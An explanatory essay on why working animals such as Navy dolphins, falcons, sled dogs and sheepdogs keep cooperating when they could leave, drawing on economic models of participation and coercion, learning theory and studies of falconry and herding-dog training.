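# What working-animal partnerships show about keeping cooperation from an agent that could leave

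## Which working animals could leave, and what might hold them?

Working animals hunt, herd sheep, pull sleds and search for explosives, most of them under some physical hold, such as a harness, a leash or a fence. Some jobs can't be done under a hold. A falcon cannot chase a grouse on a string, and a sheepdog that has to circle a flock on a hillside spends much of its day far from the shepherd. American naval trainers have worked with dolphins and sea lions since 1959, according to *Marine Mammal Program* by NIWC Pacific, the Navy centre that manages the work. The animals now find mines and recover equipment in the open sea. The U.S. Navy reported in the early 2000s that it released them almost daily without a tether, and that only a few had ever failed to return.

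A handler, the person who directs a working animal and is responsible for what it does, cannot explain the job to a dolphin or promise it something for next week. The animals that come back must therefore do so either because of what happens to them when they stay or leave, or because of what they already wanted.

### Leaving, refusing and slacking

Cram, van der Wal and colleagues (2022), in *The ecology and evolution of human-wildlife cooperation*, use "cooperation" only when both parties change what they do in response to each other in order to reach a common goal. They use "mutualism" more broadly, for any interaction between two species that benefits both. A bat that eats the insects around a house is in a mutualism with the owner, even if the owner has never noticed the bat.

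Exit means leaving the partnership or ceasing to take part in it. An animal can exit by flying off, or by staying where it is and refusing to work. In March 2019 the musher Nicolas Petit was leading the Iditarod, a thousand-mile sled dog race across Alaska, and had covered more than three-quarters of the distance. Two of his ten dogs got into a fight and he yelled at one of them. "And then they wouldn't go anymore, anywhere," Petit said in Anchorage Daily News' *From lead to scratch* (2019). He camped with them on the sea ice and dropped out the next evening. Critics thought he had run the team too hard. In Anchorage Daily News' *Iditarod leader whose dogs refused to run counters critics* (2019), Petit blamed the dogs' bad memory of getting lost in a blizzard near the same spot a year earlier, and said they had not slowed down beforehand as tired dogs would. The cause probably can't be settled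 now, but on either explanation the harness kept the dogs attached to the sled without making them pull it.

Slacking is harder to spot than outright refusal. A search dog that sniffs half-heartedly along a row of suitcases looks much like one that is trying. Sometimes force can't prevent slacking. *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics* gives the example of monkeys in neuroscience laboratories, which nobody can physically force to solve a problem or make a decision. A monkey in pain or distress may stop, or lose concentration until its data are worthless. In *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, the biologist Michael Cant (2010) notes something similar among animals that breed in groups. A subordinate may be able to shirk more easily than a dominant can make it help, so the weaker animal can be the stronger bargainer. Some writers on working dogs think people should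 give way to refusal as well as expect it. Kiiroja, Gadbois and Fenton (2025), in *PTSD assistance dogs*, want handlers to respect a dog's dissent when it persists.

An outside option is what an agent would get if it left. Even if the agent never leaves, this option limits how badly a partner can treat the agent before leaving becomes the better choice. On Cant's account, an animal has no real outside option if every alternative is worse than staying and getting no share of what the partnership gains.

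### A rough scale of freedom

Working animals differ widely in how much a person could do to stop them from leaving. The table lists them from least to most free.

| Animal at work | What holds it during the work | What it would have if it left |
|---|---|---|
| Sled dog or search dog on a line | The line, though it can still refuse | Little that it can reach |
| Sheepdog in an open field | Nothing physical; its food and home are at the farm | The life of a stray |
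| Falcon in free flight | Nothing, once it is in the air | Wild prey |
| Navy dolphin released at sea | Nothing physical | Wild fish, perhaps without company |
| Wild honeyguide | Nothing at any time; nobody owns it | The life it already leads |

The greater honeyguide is an African bird that leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax that the people leave behind. Biologists class this as one of a small group of cases of human–wildlife cooperation, which van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022) define in *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* as free-living wild animals and humans actively coordinating their behaviour to achieve a mutually beneficial outcome. Their definition excludes animals that people coerce and animals from domesticated lineages. Cram and colleagues define domestication in their glossary as a relationship lasting many generations in which one species takes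 control of another's reproduction or care. The definition of human–wildlife cooperation therefore excludes sheepdogs, which are domesticated, and also captive falcons if captivity counts as coercion. The University of Cambridge's *Cooperation between humans and wild animals* makes a similar distinction, listing falcons and sheepdogs among the animals that people control through domestication and captivity.

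That line is sensible for a biologist interested in how such partnerships evolve, but someone asking what keeps a partner from leaving needs the animals on both sides of it. Wild partners are the nearest thing to a clean test, since the humans can't confine them or control their breeding. But there are very few of them. Van der Wal and colleagues count only honeyguides and some dolphin populations as still active, and every case known to science is about getting food, so the animal's reward comes from the joint catch. A wild dolphin has no such reason to look for mines. Captive and domesticated animals do jobs whose product is of no use to them, and their handlers can vary the terms and observe the effect. With these animals, though, one can never be quite sure how much of the cooperation comes from the terms and how much from confinement.

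### The participation condition

An agent that can leave will tend to stay only if staying is worth at least as much to it as leaving, once the cost of getting away comes off:

value of staying ≥ value of leaving − cost of leaving

This is the participation condition, and economists apply it to human workers, including unfree ones. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can use force as well as pay. The worker accepts the employer's terms only if

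a(w_h − p_h) + (1 − a)(w_l − p_l) − c(a) ≥ ū − g

The left side is the value of staying. The worker's effort, a, is also the probability that the work succeeds. Success brings a wage w_h and a punishment p_h, failure brings w_l and p_l (any of these can be zero), and c(a) is what the effort costs the worker. On the right side, ū is the outside option and g is the harm the employer does to a worker who leaves. The economists call g "guns", though it also covers measures such as posting guards and confiscating identity papers.

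Punishment for bad work is on the left side of that formula, where it makes staying worse. A handler who punishes an animal therefore has to make up for the loss elsewhere, usually with a leash, but a falcon in the air isn't on one.

The model also has a separate constraint for effort, since a worker who has accepted the job still chooses how hard to work. If slacking counts as exit, then choosing how hard to work is also choosing whether to take part, and the animal is in effect making that choice all day.

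There are four ways to make the condition hold:

1. Make staying better. Feed the animal for its work, play with it, keep it safe.
2. Make the outside option worse. Remove or spoil what it would find elsewhere.
3. Make leaving costlier. Tie it, fence it in, or punish it for running away.
4. Change what the animal wants. Breed it, train it or alter its condition until the job appeals to it more, or the alternatives less.

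Making it harder to leave and making life elsewhere worse both reduce what an animal gains by leaving, but they are quite different ways to treat an animal. A fence can't hold a falcon once it has taken off, but a moor without prey gives it a reason to return however far it has flown.

The fourth can start long before the animal is born. Warrior Canine Connection, an American organisation that breeds assistance dogs for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, examines 12 generations of each dog's pedigree. According to Kiiroja and colleagues, it selects for dogs that are eager to please and have very little drive to chase prey. Chasing a passing rabbit is hardly an outside option for such a dog.

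The Navy's dolphins show how the four combine, though the evidence on any one of them can be thin. The dolphins can find food outside. Ridgway, Samuelson Dibble and Baird put video cameras on dolphins swimming freely in San Diego Bay, and one caught 69 wild fish and another caught 40. Company may be harder to find. MyBaseGuide's *Marine Mammal Program* says wild pods usually shut out a Navy dolphin that tries to join, but a guide to military bases is a weak source on dolphin society. *Use of Dolphins by the U.S. Navy*, by Dolphin Project, which campaigns to end the programme, alleges that the Navy puts a band round the animals' snouts to stop them feeding at sea. If so, that is a literal example of the second way. During the 2003 Iraq war, a dolphin called Tacoma went off for about 48 hours at the port of Umm Qasr. "They always come home," a handler said in the Southeast Missourian's *The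 dolphin platoon is Navy's most effective mine-finding team*, adding that the animals did carry tracking devices.

Value here means whatever draws an animal toward staying or leaving, and doesn't imply that the animal calculates. It can change suddenly even when no one makes a better offer. Irvine's *Behavioral Changes in Dolphins in a Strange Environment* describes ten trained dolphins that were moved from concrete tanks to net pens in a murky lagoon to prepare for their first release at sea. Their behaviour changed abruptly, and on four occasions animals wandered away from the pens and stopped responding as trained. Petit's dogs may be a similar case, if he was right about the blizzard. The participation condition is a decent guide to how an animal will behave once settled, but a poor guide to what it will do when frightened.

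### When is an animal a volunteer?

Scientists often describe research animals as taking part voluntarily. Palmer, Greenhough and colleagues (2023) reviewed well over a hundred publications for *What Do Scientists Mean When They Talk About Research Animals “Volunteering”?* and found that the word often meant only that nobody was physically restraining the animal. An unrestrained animal may still be kept from leaving in other ways. Farmers use the term "voluntary milking", for instance, even in dairy barns where a one-way layout means a cow must go through the milking robot to reach food and water.

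The same article describes a comparison that comes close to measuring an outside option. Researchers offered cognitive tests to rhesus macaques in a laboratory and to others living free at a field station. Both groups had free access to the apparatus and got food for correct answers, and neither was kept hungry beforehand. Every laboratory monkey took part, compared with 51% of those at the field station, excluding infants. The two groups probably differed in other ways, such as how used they were to people and equipment, so captivity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the participation condition, because the monkeys with fewer other things to do were more willing to work for the same kind of reward.

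Coercing a working animal means securing its work by pain, threat, restraint or deliberate deprivation. Hunger is the hard case to judge. Falconers fly a bird at its flying weight, when it is healthy but hungry enough to hunt and return. Some laboratories keep monkeys hungry or thirsty so that they will perform tasks. Palmer and colleagues report that staff at British laboratories suggested their monkeys might look forward to the tasks, and that an animal protection group called this view of a thirsty monkey "preposterous".

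Philosophers have a similar argument about people. A threat proposes to make someone worse off and an offer proposes to make them better off, so telling them apart requires a baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* describes Robert Nozick's distinction between two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. If an animal would normally go hungry, food for work is an offer. If a keeper owes a captive animal its food anyway, withholding it until the animal works starts to look like a threat. David Zimmerman, another philosopher Kiener discusses, thought that even an offer can coerce if the person making it also blocks the way to something better. That test seems the most useful for animals because it depends on facts one can check. It counts heavily against the laboratory, where a thirsty monkey has nowhere else to drink. It counts less against the falconer, whose bird can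 catch its own food in flight, though the bird did not choose to be hungry.

Hunger belongs with the fourth way because it changes what the animal wants. But it makes all food more valuable to the animal, including food it could get by leaving, so it helps the handler only as long as the handler is the more reliable source of food.

### How an animal learns that staying pays

An animal learns most of what it expects from staying or leaving, and psychologists have a few terms for how. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. If a dog sits more often because it gets biscuits for sitting, the biscuits are reinforcement. A pat on the head that doesn't make the dog sit more often is not reinforcement, even if the owner meant it as a reward. Relief, like pleasure, can reinforce behaviour, as when drivers buckle up to silence the seat-belt chime.

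The reward can be something other than food. *A Quantitative Assessment of Trainers-Dolphins’ Interactions in the Absence of Food Reward* concerns the Dolphin Reef in Eilat, Israel, where trainers feed the dolphins separately from training sessions and reward them with cheers, clapping and petting. The reward can also be intrinsic, meaning that it comes from doing the task itself, as when someone does a jigsaw puzzle for fun. Palmer and colleagues give play, hunting and exploration as examples in animals. A handler does not have to provide an intrinsic reward, but may not be able to withhold it.

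Punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it less frequent. A child who touches a hot pan is slower to touch the next one. The cause of the pain is clear in that case, but when a person punishes an animal, the animal may connect the pain or noise with something else happening at the time. When Petit yelled at one dog for bullying another, the sled stopped instead of the bullying.

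Extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour that no longer brings its reward. It generally takes much longer after intermittent reward, meaning reward on some occasions and not others. People usually stop putting coins into a broken vending machine after one or two, because the machine used to work every time and a single failure suggests that something has changed. An angler may go on casting for hours without a bite, because long stretches without a catch are normal in fishing.

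Coming back when called is a learned behaviour, and it will fade if the animal stops getting anything for it. An animal can also learn to stay away, as when a falcon kills and eats out of sight of the falconer and so is rewarded for not returning.

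## Why does a trained falcon come back?

A trained falcon comes back mainly because it is hungry and has learned that the falconer is its surest source of food. Falconers disagree about how much anything else matters. Most of the training happens before the bird first flies free, because after that, if it settles in a distant tree, the falconer can do little except show it meat.

In *Literature review*, Goodman, Roberts and Bicknell (2025) surveyed writing on falconry for Natural England, a public body that licenses the taking of wild birds. They found that training has changed very little over the centuries, apart from some refinements for commercial use and animal welfare. A Victorian manual such as Michell's *The Art and Practice of Hawking* (1900) is therefore still a reasonable guide to the order of the training steps. Falconers use "hawk" loosely for any bird of prey they fly, including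 falcons.

### From the glove to the first kill

The first step is getting the bird used to people, which falconers call manning. Michell's wild-caught hawks arrived frightened and furious. The falconer put a leather hood over the bird's eyes and straps called jesses on its legs, then kept it awake all night on a gloved fist. Michell thought this made a hawk tame three or four times as quickly. The falconer then carried it about for days or weeks, first in dim rooms and later past dogs, horses and children, avoiding sudden movements, even to brush a gnat from one eye. A wild merlin, one of the smallest falcons, might be tame in a few days, but taming an adult peregrine in under a month was an achievement to be proud of.

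Some falconers still do much the same. Lydia Ash, in The Modern Apprentice, a guide for beginners, describes keeping a newly trapped bird awake for more than 24 hours, with an empty stomach, while household life goes on around it. Many birds come out of this calm around almost anything, but it is also common for a bird to develop a lasting fear of something specific, such as hats or red dogs. The alternative is to keep the bird in the dark and let in the light a little at a time, which can take a month. Ash reports that many of these birds can fly at much higher weights, with less risk of loss. This is a falconer's impression and not a trial result, but it makes sense. Fear discourages a bird from flying to a person, so a less frightened bird needs less hunger to come back.

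The bird also has to learn to eat on the glove, and a newly caught one usually refuses. Michell would touch its shoulder with a finger, and when it struck out in anger, he would slip a piece of raw beef where the finger had been. Eventually a scrap stuck in its beak and it swallowed. Over the following days it reached for food, then stepped sideways for it, and finally jumped to the glove, perhaps only an inch at first. Michell warned against teasing the bird with meat it couldn't get, because it had to learn that it would get the food it was offered.

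Next the falconer ties a long light line, the creance, to the bird and calls it from increasing distances. Michell worked up to a hundred yards or more. Falcons learn to come to a lure, a padded weight with wings and meat attached that the falconer swings on a cord, while goshawks and sparrowhawks learn to come to the fist. A wild-caught falcon can be slow to learn what a lure is for. It may stare at a dead pigeon without seeming to recognize it as food, and Michell would then cover the lure with chopped meat and let the bird walk to it.

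For the first free flight, the falconer takes off the line and changes as little else as possible. Michell normally fed his hawks at about eleven in the morning, but on this day he waited until after noon so the bird would be hungrier. He suspected that some birds had never noticed the line and so had already thought themselves free for days.

Then the bird starts to hunt. It may chase prey straight from the falconer's fist, or circle overhead until people or dogs flush something beneath it. Michell noted that even wild hawks sometimes circle above a person walking, in case the person flushes game. Flushing gives the falconer something to offer besides scraps, since a bird hunting alone has to find its own prey.

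A successful hunt creates a problem because the bird now has far more food than the falconer ever offered on the glove. Michell approached slowly and at an angle, looking elsewhere, and knelt or crawled the last few feet with a piece of meat held out. If the prey was unappetising, such as a rook, he worked a fresh pigeon under the hawk's foot and drew the rook away. After a first kill he let the bird eat nearly all it could hold. A bird that loses its meal when the falconer arrives may start flying off with its kills, which Michell considered one of the most dangerous habits a hawk could acquire. Modern trainers report a similar problem with small deceptions. *Husbandry and Management Guidelines For Demonstration Birds* (Habben and Parry-Jones, 2016) links frantic behaviour around food to several causes, including trainers luring a bird with one piece of meat and then swapping it for a smaller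 one.

### What flying weight measures

Falconers weigh a bird every day and note how it behaves to find its flying weight, at which it is hungry enough to return but still healthy. In their guidelines for zoos that put on flying displays, Habben and Parry-Jones say a male kestrel might fly well between 198 and 208 grams, and a female Harris's hawk, a larger American species, between 1,049 and 1,070 grams. The kestrel's range spans 10 grams, about the weight of two sheets of office paper. These ranges aren't standards for the species, because two siblings of the same sex can fly at quite different weights.

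A bird above its usual weight range has less reason to fly to a scrap of meat on a glove, because it has eaten and the flight takes effort. In the extreme case, Michell found that a hawk that had gorged on its own kill would generally ignore any lure until it had coughed up the pellet of fur and feathers from that meal, which might not happen until hours after sunrise the next day.

A bird below this weight range is weak, and a small one may die. Michell wrote that "a thin hawk is a disgrace to the trainer," and Habben and Parry-Jones advise flying a bird at the highest weight at which it still responds. Weight is only a rough guide to appetite. Cold weather and approaching dusk make a bird hungrier, and exercise adds muscle, which a falconer can't tell from fat by weight alone.

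*Transcendence in sagebrush country* (Bradshaw, 2010) shows how rough a guide weight can be. Bradshaw had flown Harris's hawks for 28 seasons, and in the last few had hunted with them every day for weeks in the empty sagebrush of the western United States. Six females flew there at weights averaging 203 grams, or 25%, above their weights at first kill. One of them, Shadow, made its first kill at 823 grams and later caught jackrabbits at up to 1,111 grams. The birds had put on muscle and were burning several times as much food. When Bradshaw reduced another hawk's weight by 40 to 60 grams to get more control for a trip with other falconers, the hawk, Vici, hunted without its usual energy. It recovered the day after a large meal.

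### A toy example

Some invented numbers show how hunger can bring one bird back and fail with another. Suppose a bird does whichever thing has the highest net value:

net value = hunger × expected food − effort

Returning to the glove yields 30 units of food for 5 units of effort. A successful hunt on its own yields 150 units for 10 units of effort, but a young bird succeeds only 10% of the time, so its expected food is 15 units. Sitting in a tree yields no food and takes no effort.

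| Bird | Flying to the glove | Hunting alone | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry beginner (hunger 1, kills 10% of the time) | 30 − 5 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 | Returns |
| Fed beginner (hunger 0.1, kills 10% of the time) | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1.5 − 10 = −8.5 | Stays in the tree |
| Hungry expert (hunger 1, kills 40% of the time) | 30 − 5 = 25 | 60 − 10 = 50 | Leaves |

With these numbers, a hungry bird starts to prefer hunting alone once it kills a little over 23% of the time. No level of hunger brings the expert back to the glove. Making it hungrier doesn't help, because hunger multiplies the value of wild food as well. At half the hunger, the glove is worth 10 and hunting 20, and below a sixth of the hunger, neither is worth the effort.

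The falconer has to improve the offer instead. A reward of more than 55 units would be enough, which is one reason to be generous after a kill. The falconer can also help the bird hunt. If flushing game raises the expert bird's success rate from 40% to 60%, hunting with the falconer is worth 80 units and hunting alone is worth 50, provided the falconer lets the bird eat as much as it would have eaten by itself. This matters because falconers want skilled hunters, and the better a bird hunts, the better it would do on its own.

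The formula leaves out fear, habit and company. Bradshaw's hawks are a good test of how much that omission matters, since they killed expertly, ate their fill every day and still came home. Bradshaw credits routine, the pleasure of the chase and a social bond, because Harris's hawks, unlike peregrines, hunt in family groups in the wild and seem to treat a falconer as one of the group. Weight still matters somewhat, even with these birds. Bradshaw reports that some become choosy about prey and go off to hunt on their own when they get too heavy.

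### Training that leans less on hunger

Some trainers prefer to talk about operant conditioning, which means learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour. Weight control also involves operant conditioning, since a hungry falcon that flies to the glove and gets a piece of quail is learning from the result. Trainers differ in how much they rely on the bird's hunger and how much on the timing and variety of the rewards.

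Ash, who credits the falconer Steve Layman with bringing these methods into the sport, uses a short whistle as a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that comes to work as a reward because food has so often followed it. The whistle can mark the exact moment when the bird does the right thing, even at a distance. Ash then gives food at irregular intervals, which makes the behaviour fade more slowly, and rewards only the best attempts, such as the fastest jumps to the fist.

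Amy Fennell and Steve Martin, who train birds for shows at the company Natural Encounters, explain in *The 'Naked' Truth* how they fly some birds of prey without jesses, the straps attached to a bird's legs. The trainer begins with days or weeks of pleasant encounters, approaching only when the bird's posture looks receptive and backing off when it doesn't. Fennell and Martin think birds find control over their own movements rewarding in itself. They warn that holding a bird by its jesses involves punishment, which can produce avoidance and aggression. They raised two owls and a kite without jesses from the start, but kept them on their harpy eagles for walks among crowds of visitors carrying balloons and umbrellas.

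They say a skilled trainer can teach a bird to return reliably without reducing its food or weight "to unhealthy levels", which leaves room for some reduction. Their evidence is a set of cases from their own collection, with no matched birds trained the usual way, so it can't show how much the better technique reduces the need for hunger.

What brings a trained bird back depends largely on its species. Habben and Parry-Jones report that parrots will work for favourite treats that trainers leave out of their normal diet. Crows and caracaras, which hide food for later, will work for it when the supply seems uncertain, even if they don't want to eat it yet. Birds that live in flocks will follow a few trained leaders home. Trainers have fewer such incentives to use with most birds of prey. A bird that carries its reward to a branch and stores it there has little reason to return to the glove.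 Habben and Parry-Jones conclude that most parent-reared birds that fly free come back for food. Good training can probably reduce how hungry a solitary falcon must be to return, but there is little evidence that it can remove the need for hunger.

### Why falconers don't punish

In *The practice of falconry and aviculture and the role of wild take*, a set of interviews for Natural England (Hoggett, Fitzwater and colleagues, 2025), one falconer said, "You cannot chastise a bird of prey." The falconer explained that dogs, cats, cows and horses are mammals and respond to certain social signals that birds of prey don't have. A dog that hears an angry voice may try to make peace, but a falcon hears only an alarming noise from the person it is supposed to fly to.

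Timing adds to the problem with punishment. If a bird sulks in a tree for an hour and is scolded when it comes down, the scolding punishes its return. Separate experiments have examined whether punishment keeps other animals working, but a bird in the air can leave within seconds.

Earlier falconers sometimes punished a bird while it was on the fist and couldn't leave. Michell quotes Turbervile, an early English authority, who advised giving a bird that kept biting some garlic or bitter aloes to bite on. This was shrewd because the bad taste came from the bite rather than from the falconer's temper.

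### How often birds leave

Michell wrote that strangers often asked falconers whether their hawks always came back, and that a falconer who rashly said yes might lose one on the next flight. The figures support him, though they are imperfect.

Kenward (2009) reports in *Conservation Values from Falconry* that before 1970, falconers in the United Kingdom flew only species that were native or could have been, and lost or released most of these birds within a year. Goshawks, which were expensive imports, had the fewest first-year losses and releases, but 52% were eventually lost or released, enough to re-establish a wild population in Britain. These figures count birds that owners deliberately released along with those they lost. Releasing birds was normal practice in some places. Falconers in the Middle East traditionally had a strong incentive to free their falcons after the hunting season,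 because fresh meat was hard to provide before refrigeration. The lower first-year figure for goshawks may also partly reflect how owners behaved, since they presumably guarded and searched for an expensive bird more carefully.

Fleming, Douse and Williams (2011), in *Captive breeding of peregrine and other falcons in Great Britain*, report more than 1,500 escapes of captive falcons between 1983 and 2007, or roughly 60 a year. Comparing that figure with the more than 7,800 falcons registered in 2007 understates the loss rate among birds that people actually flew, though the totals don't show by how much. The captive population had grown substantially by then, and much of the growth came from breeding hybrids for export, so many of the registered falcons may never have flown free. Natural England's *Licence determination record* (2020) describes falconry escapes as "relatively commonplace".

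Michell blamed carelessness, such as badly tied leashes, for a large share of losses. He also thought the best hawks were the most likely to be lost, because they flew farthest and made the hardest flights. In the toy example, they also had the least need of a falconer. Birds also leave for reasons other than having a better option. Habben and Parry-Jones consider it inevitable that a display bird will fly off at some point, and the causes they list include strong wind, loud noises, a change of presenter's shirt and attacks by wild birds.

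A hawk that escaped with its leash on was liable to tangle it in a tree and die hanging upside down. This danger doesn't keep a bird from leaving, because the bird doesn't know about it.

Lost birds vary in how long they stay tame. Michell mentions a falcon that went missing in spring and was nearly as tame as before when somebody caught it more than twenty weeks later. Another hawk turned so wild in a week that its trainer had to start almost from scratch. To recover a bird, Michell would search at dawn near where it had last killed, watch for panicking rooks, and fly a second hawk to draw it in.

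He also listened for bells. Falconers traditionally fix small closed bells, one or two centimetres long, to a bird's legs or tail, and many now add a radio transmitter. Habben and Parry-Jones describe transmitters weighing from under 4 grams to 12 grams and advise keeping the load to 2% of body weight, so a 200-gram kestrel should carry no more than 4 grams. Satellite trackers can show a bird's position on a phone, but their batteries run down sooner.

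A transmitter lets the falconer go to the bird, but gives the bird no new reason to return. Its most useful effect may be that a lost hawk spends less time feeding itself and so has fewer chances to learn that it can. Tracking may also allow falconers to fly heavier birds, since a bird that ignores the glove may be a long walk away but isn't necessarily lost.

### Is managed hunger coercion?

If coercion includes deliberately depriving an animal to make it work, a falconer who withholds food until a bird will fly to the glove seems to be coercing it. Withholding food can also harm the bird. Habben and Parry-Jones cite reports of stunted growth in show birds whose trainers restricted their food in the first year, and warn that cutting food too early can leave a bird screaming and begging like a chick.

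They nevertheless defend the practice when experienced people do it with care. Raptors in aviaries often get all they can eat, and post-mortems frequently find them fat and in poor condition, yet few people ask about their welfare. They argue that a managed diet brings a captive bird closer to the condition of a wild one. Trainers' organisations take a similar position. The International Association of Avian Trainers and Educators, in *Food Management and Weight Management* (revised 2019), calls positive reinforcement, with food as one important reinforcer, the most ethical form of training. It defines weight management as aiming for the highest weight and the most food that still produce the desired behaviour.

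This is a decent answer to the charge of cruelty but not to the charge of coercion, since someone in excellent health can still be under duress. The comparison with neglected aviary birds also sets too low a standard, because a keeper could exercise a bird and feed it properly. The association's own *Free Flight for Programs* (2025) tells trainers to use the least intrusive effective methods and to avoid aversive ones whenever possible, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a frightened bird awake and hungry all night.

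Whether it is coercive to manage a falcon's hunger depends more on the bird's alternatives than on its weight. Under Zimmerman's test, an offer is coercive if the person making it also blocks something better. The falconer fails this test for most of the day, because a bird in its quarters cannot hunt. A bird in flight can hunt for itself, but only an experienced hunter gains much from that freedom, since a beginner may catch only one animal in ten tries. Managed hunger therefore looks most like coercion in the first weeks, when the bird is tied, frightened and unable to support itself. It looks least like coercion with a fit adult that kills most days and flies close to its resting weight. The problem can also arise without captivity, since some African honey-hunters deliberately keep wild honeyguides hungry.

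Falconers tend to describe the bird's return as a choice. The falconer who said that raptors can't be chastised also told Hoggett and colleagues that "every single time that bird is choosing to come back". Another said that some falconers don't care about catching anything and get their joy from watching a bird that could disappear decide not to. The interviewers warn that these falconers may be unusually keen, because they had already volunteered opinions to a government review.

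Falconers who say the bird chooses to return are right in a modest sense, since it is free to leave and has other things it could do. But the falconer weighed it that morning to make its return likely, and might well have left it at home if it had been too heavy. Some birds get back only because someone tracks their radio signal and retrieves them. The same falconer who spoke of choosing also said that the birds aren't pets and, as a rule, aren't affectionate. The bird can fairly be said to choose to return to the food, but for most species, the claim that it chooses to return to the person describes how the falconer feels.

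One could test whether hunger brings a falcon back by flying a bird that has eaten all it wants. Habben and Parry-Jones expect motivation to fall significantly in a bird that stays above its usual weight, which is why falconers weigh their birds. Bradshaw's Harris's hawks are the closest to such a test, since they ate full meals every day and still came home. But Harris's hawks are a social species, Bradshaw picked his from selected breeding lines, and the falconer took them somewhere with plenty of rabbits every morning.

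## Why does a sheepdog work without being paid in food?

A falconer carries meat into the field, but a shepherd usually doesn't. A guide to livestock dogs by 4-H, an American youth organisation, tells trainers to use "lots of praise, not food". The dog is fed at the farm, but not for each sheep it turns. It works because herding is hunting that stops before the kill, and the dog already wants to hunt.

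### A hunt that stops short

Wolves hunt in a fairly fixed order. They orient toward the prey, stare at it, stalk it, chase it, bite it, kill it, and then tear it open and eat it. In *How Dogs Work*, Coppinger and Feinstein (2015) treat each step as a motor pattern, an innate, stereotyped movement. Breeds of dog differ in which of these patterns they show and how readily.

A Border Collie at work keeps its head and body low, fixes its eyes on the sheep in a stare shepherds call "eye", and creeps toward them. Claire Wade of the University of Sydney points out in Cosmos' *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything* that a hunting predator would approach a herd in the same way. Breeders of Border Collies have exaggerated the stare, the stalk and the chase. A collie may bite a sheep at the end of a chase, but not to kill it. Udell, Ewald and colleagues contrast the breed with Airedale terriers,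 hunting dogs whose breeders want the whole hunting sequence intact.

Breeding has weakened the last steps of the hunt without getting rid of them. Coppinger and Feinstein's laboratory fed stillborn calves to Border Collies and to Anatolian shepherds, a breed that guards flocks. The collies tore the calves open and ate them, but the Anatolians couldn't get in, so the staff had to cut the carcasses for them. A collie can therefore still deal with a carcass. It mostly lacks the step from chasing a live sheep to killing it, though that step remains stronger in some dogs than in others. The American Society of Animal Science (2024) describes a field test, tried on 460 young French Border Collies, for identifying dogs that can move a flock without attacking it through chasing or uncontrolled biting. Breeders would have little need for such a test if every collie held back by nature.

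Guarding breeds such as the Anatolian and the Italian Maremma retain even less hunting behavior. These dogs live among the sheep and mustn't disturb them. If someone rolls a ball past a Maremma, it just watches. Coppinger and Feinstein report that some brain regions had up to four times as much dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in arousal and movement, in Border Collies as in Maremmas. They think a guarding dog cannot learn to herd, partly because its brain doesn't support the right kind of movement. The dopamine difference alone can't prove that, since an active life might raise dopamine as well as result from it.

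### Sheep as the reward

A collie's reward, then, is the pleasure of stalking and chasing. That pleasure comes from the work itself rather than from the handler, though the handler can interfere with it.

In *Training sheepdogs*, Cunnane describes a method used by Michael Gawn, a trainer in Northern Ireland. With the sheep against a fence, the trainer stands between them and the dog and tells the dog to lie down. As soon as it does, the trainer moves aside and lets it go back to the sheep. An excited dog hardly wants to lie down at that moment, but doing so becomes the quickest way to reach the sheep.

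Trainers punish a sheepdog by restricting its access to the sheep. They block its path, stop it, or end the session with "that'll do", the usual command to leave the sheep and stop working. Marschark and Baenninger (2002), in *Modification of instinctive herding dog behavior using reinforcement and punishment*, followed seven untrained dogs for several months while their owners learned to control them. The owners blocked and stopped the dogs more often than they gave them access to the sheep or praise. Marschark and Baenninger concluded that punishment may be a necessary addition to reward when a trainer is trying to change instinctive behaviour.

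That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what a study of seven dogs can support. Marschark and Baenninger had no comparison group whose owners did not use blocking, and they assumed without testing that access to sheep was rewarding. The assumption is reasonable, though, because trainers use access to teach commands and the dogs learn them.

Blocking also avoids much of what makes punishment useless with a falcon. It causes no pain, the dog can see who is blocking it, and the dog can end it within seconds by lying down. But blocking works only if the dog wants the sheep, because a dog that didn't care about them would lose nothing by being sent home.

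### Starting a young dog

Sheepdogs do some of the work without being trained to. *Miles Covered*, published by SARE, an American programme for sustainable farming, describes Jess, an eight-month-old Border Collie who knew only a "sshhh" that sent her to the sheep and a "here" that brought her back. She still kept the sheep in one group and changed position to keep them with the handler.

Cowboy Country Magazine's *Part 4* (2015) explains the positions with a clock face. The sheep are at the centre, the handler stands at six o'clock, and the dog should be at twelve. If the handler walks round to four, a dog with this tendency goes to ten. Trainers use that to teach left and right. They move so that the dog circles one way, and say the word for that direction as it goes. Later, they pair whistles with the words it knows. In Mother Earth News' *Training a Sheep Dog*, a trainer describes doing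 this in a round pen with a collie called Nell, using four ducks because Nell wasn't yet brave enough to walk up to sheep.

A New Zealand guide, Woolshed1 (2016), warns that a keen pup may forget everything it has learned when it first meets sheep, and advises letting it loose in a small paddock with quiet sheep that are used to dogs. The 4-H guide describes a longer relapse between about six and eighteen months of age, when a pup that used to come and sit on command suddenly stops listening, usually just as its working instinct is developing.

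So the handler teaches a dog that already wants to herd when to stop and which way to turn, along with a few jobs that go against its inclination. Driving means pushing the sheep away from the handler, when the dog would much rather run round and head them off. To teach it, Gawn walks beside the dog at first, sometimes with a light rope. To teach shedding, which means splitting the flock, the trainer opens a gap between the sheep and calls the dog into it.

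A sheepdog is least likely to obey a command that conflicts with its herding instinct. AKC's *Why does my dog do that* notes that a novice dog told to lie down where the stock could escape will often ignore the order, because its main concern is not to lose them. The dog disobeys out of keenness for the job.

Training can't easily make a dog keen. Arnott, Early and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Factors Associated with Success Rates of Australian Stock Herding Dogs*, surveyed 812 owners, who on average kept 80% of the dogs they acquired as working dogs. The owners gave reasons for dismissing 864 dogs. Lack of instinct or natural ability accounted for 54%, temperament for 26% and training problems for only 9%. Owners may be quicker to blame the dog than their own training, so the 9% is probably too low, but it would have to be far too low to change the order.

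### Did breeding do this?

The obvious explanation for an untrained pup that circles sheep is that its ancestors' owners bred from dogs that did the same. One part of the evidence is heritability, the share of the measured variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. As Arvelius (2014), in *Genetic Evaluation of Behaviour in Dogs*, puts it, the higher the heritability, the faster breeding can change the trait. The usual formula is

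change per generation = heritability × superiority of the chosen parents

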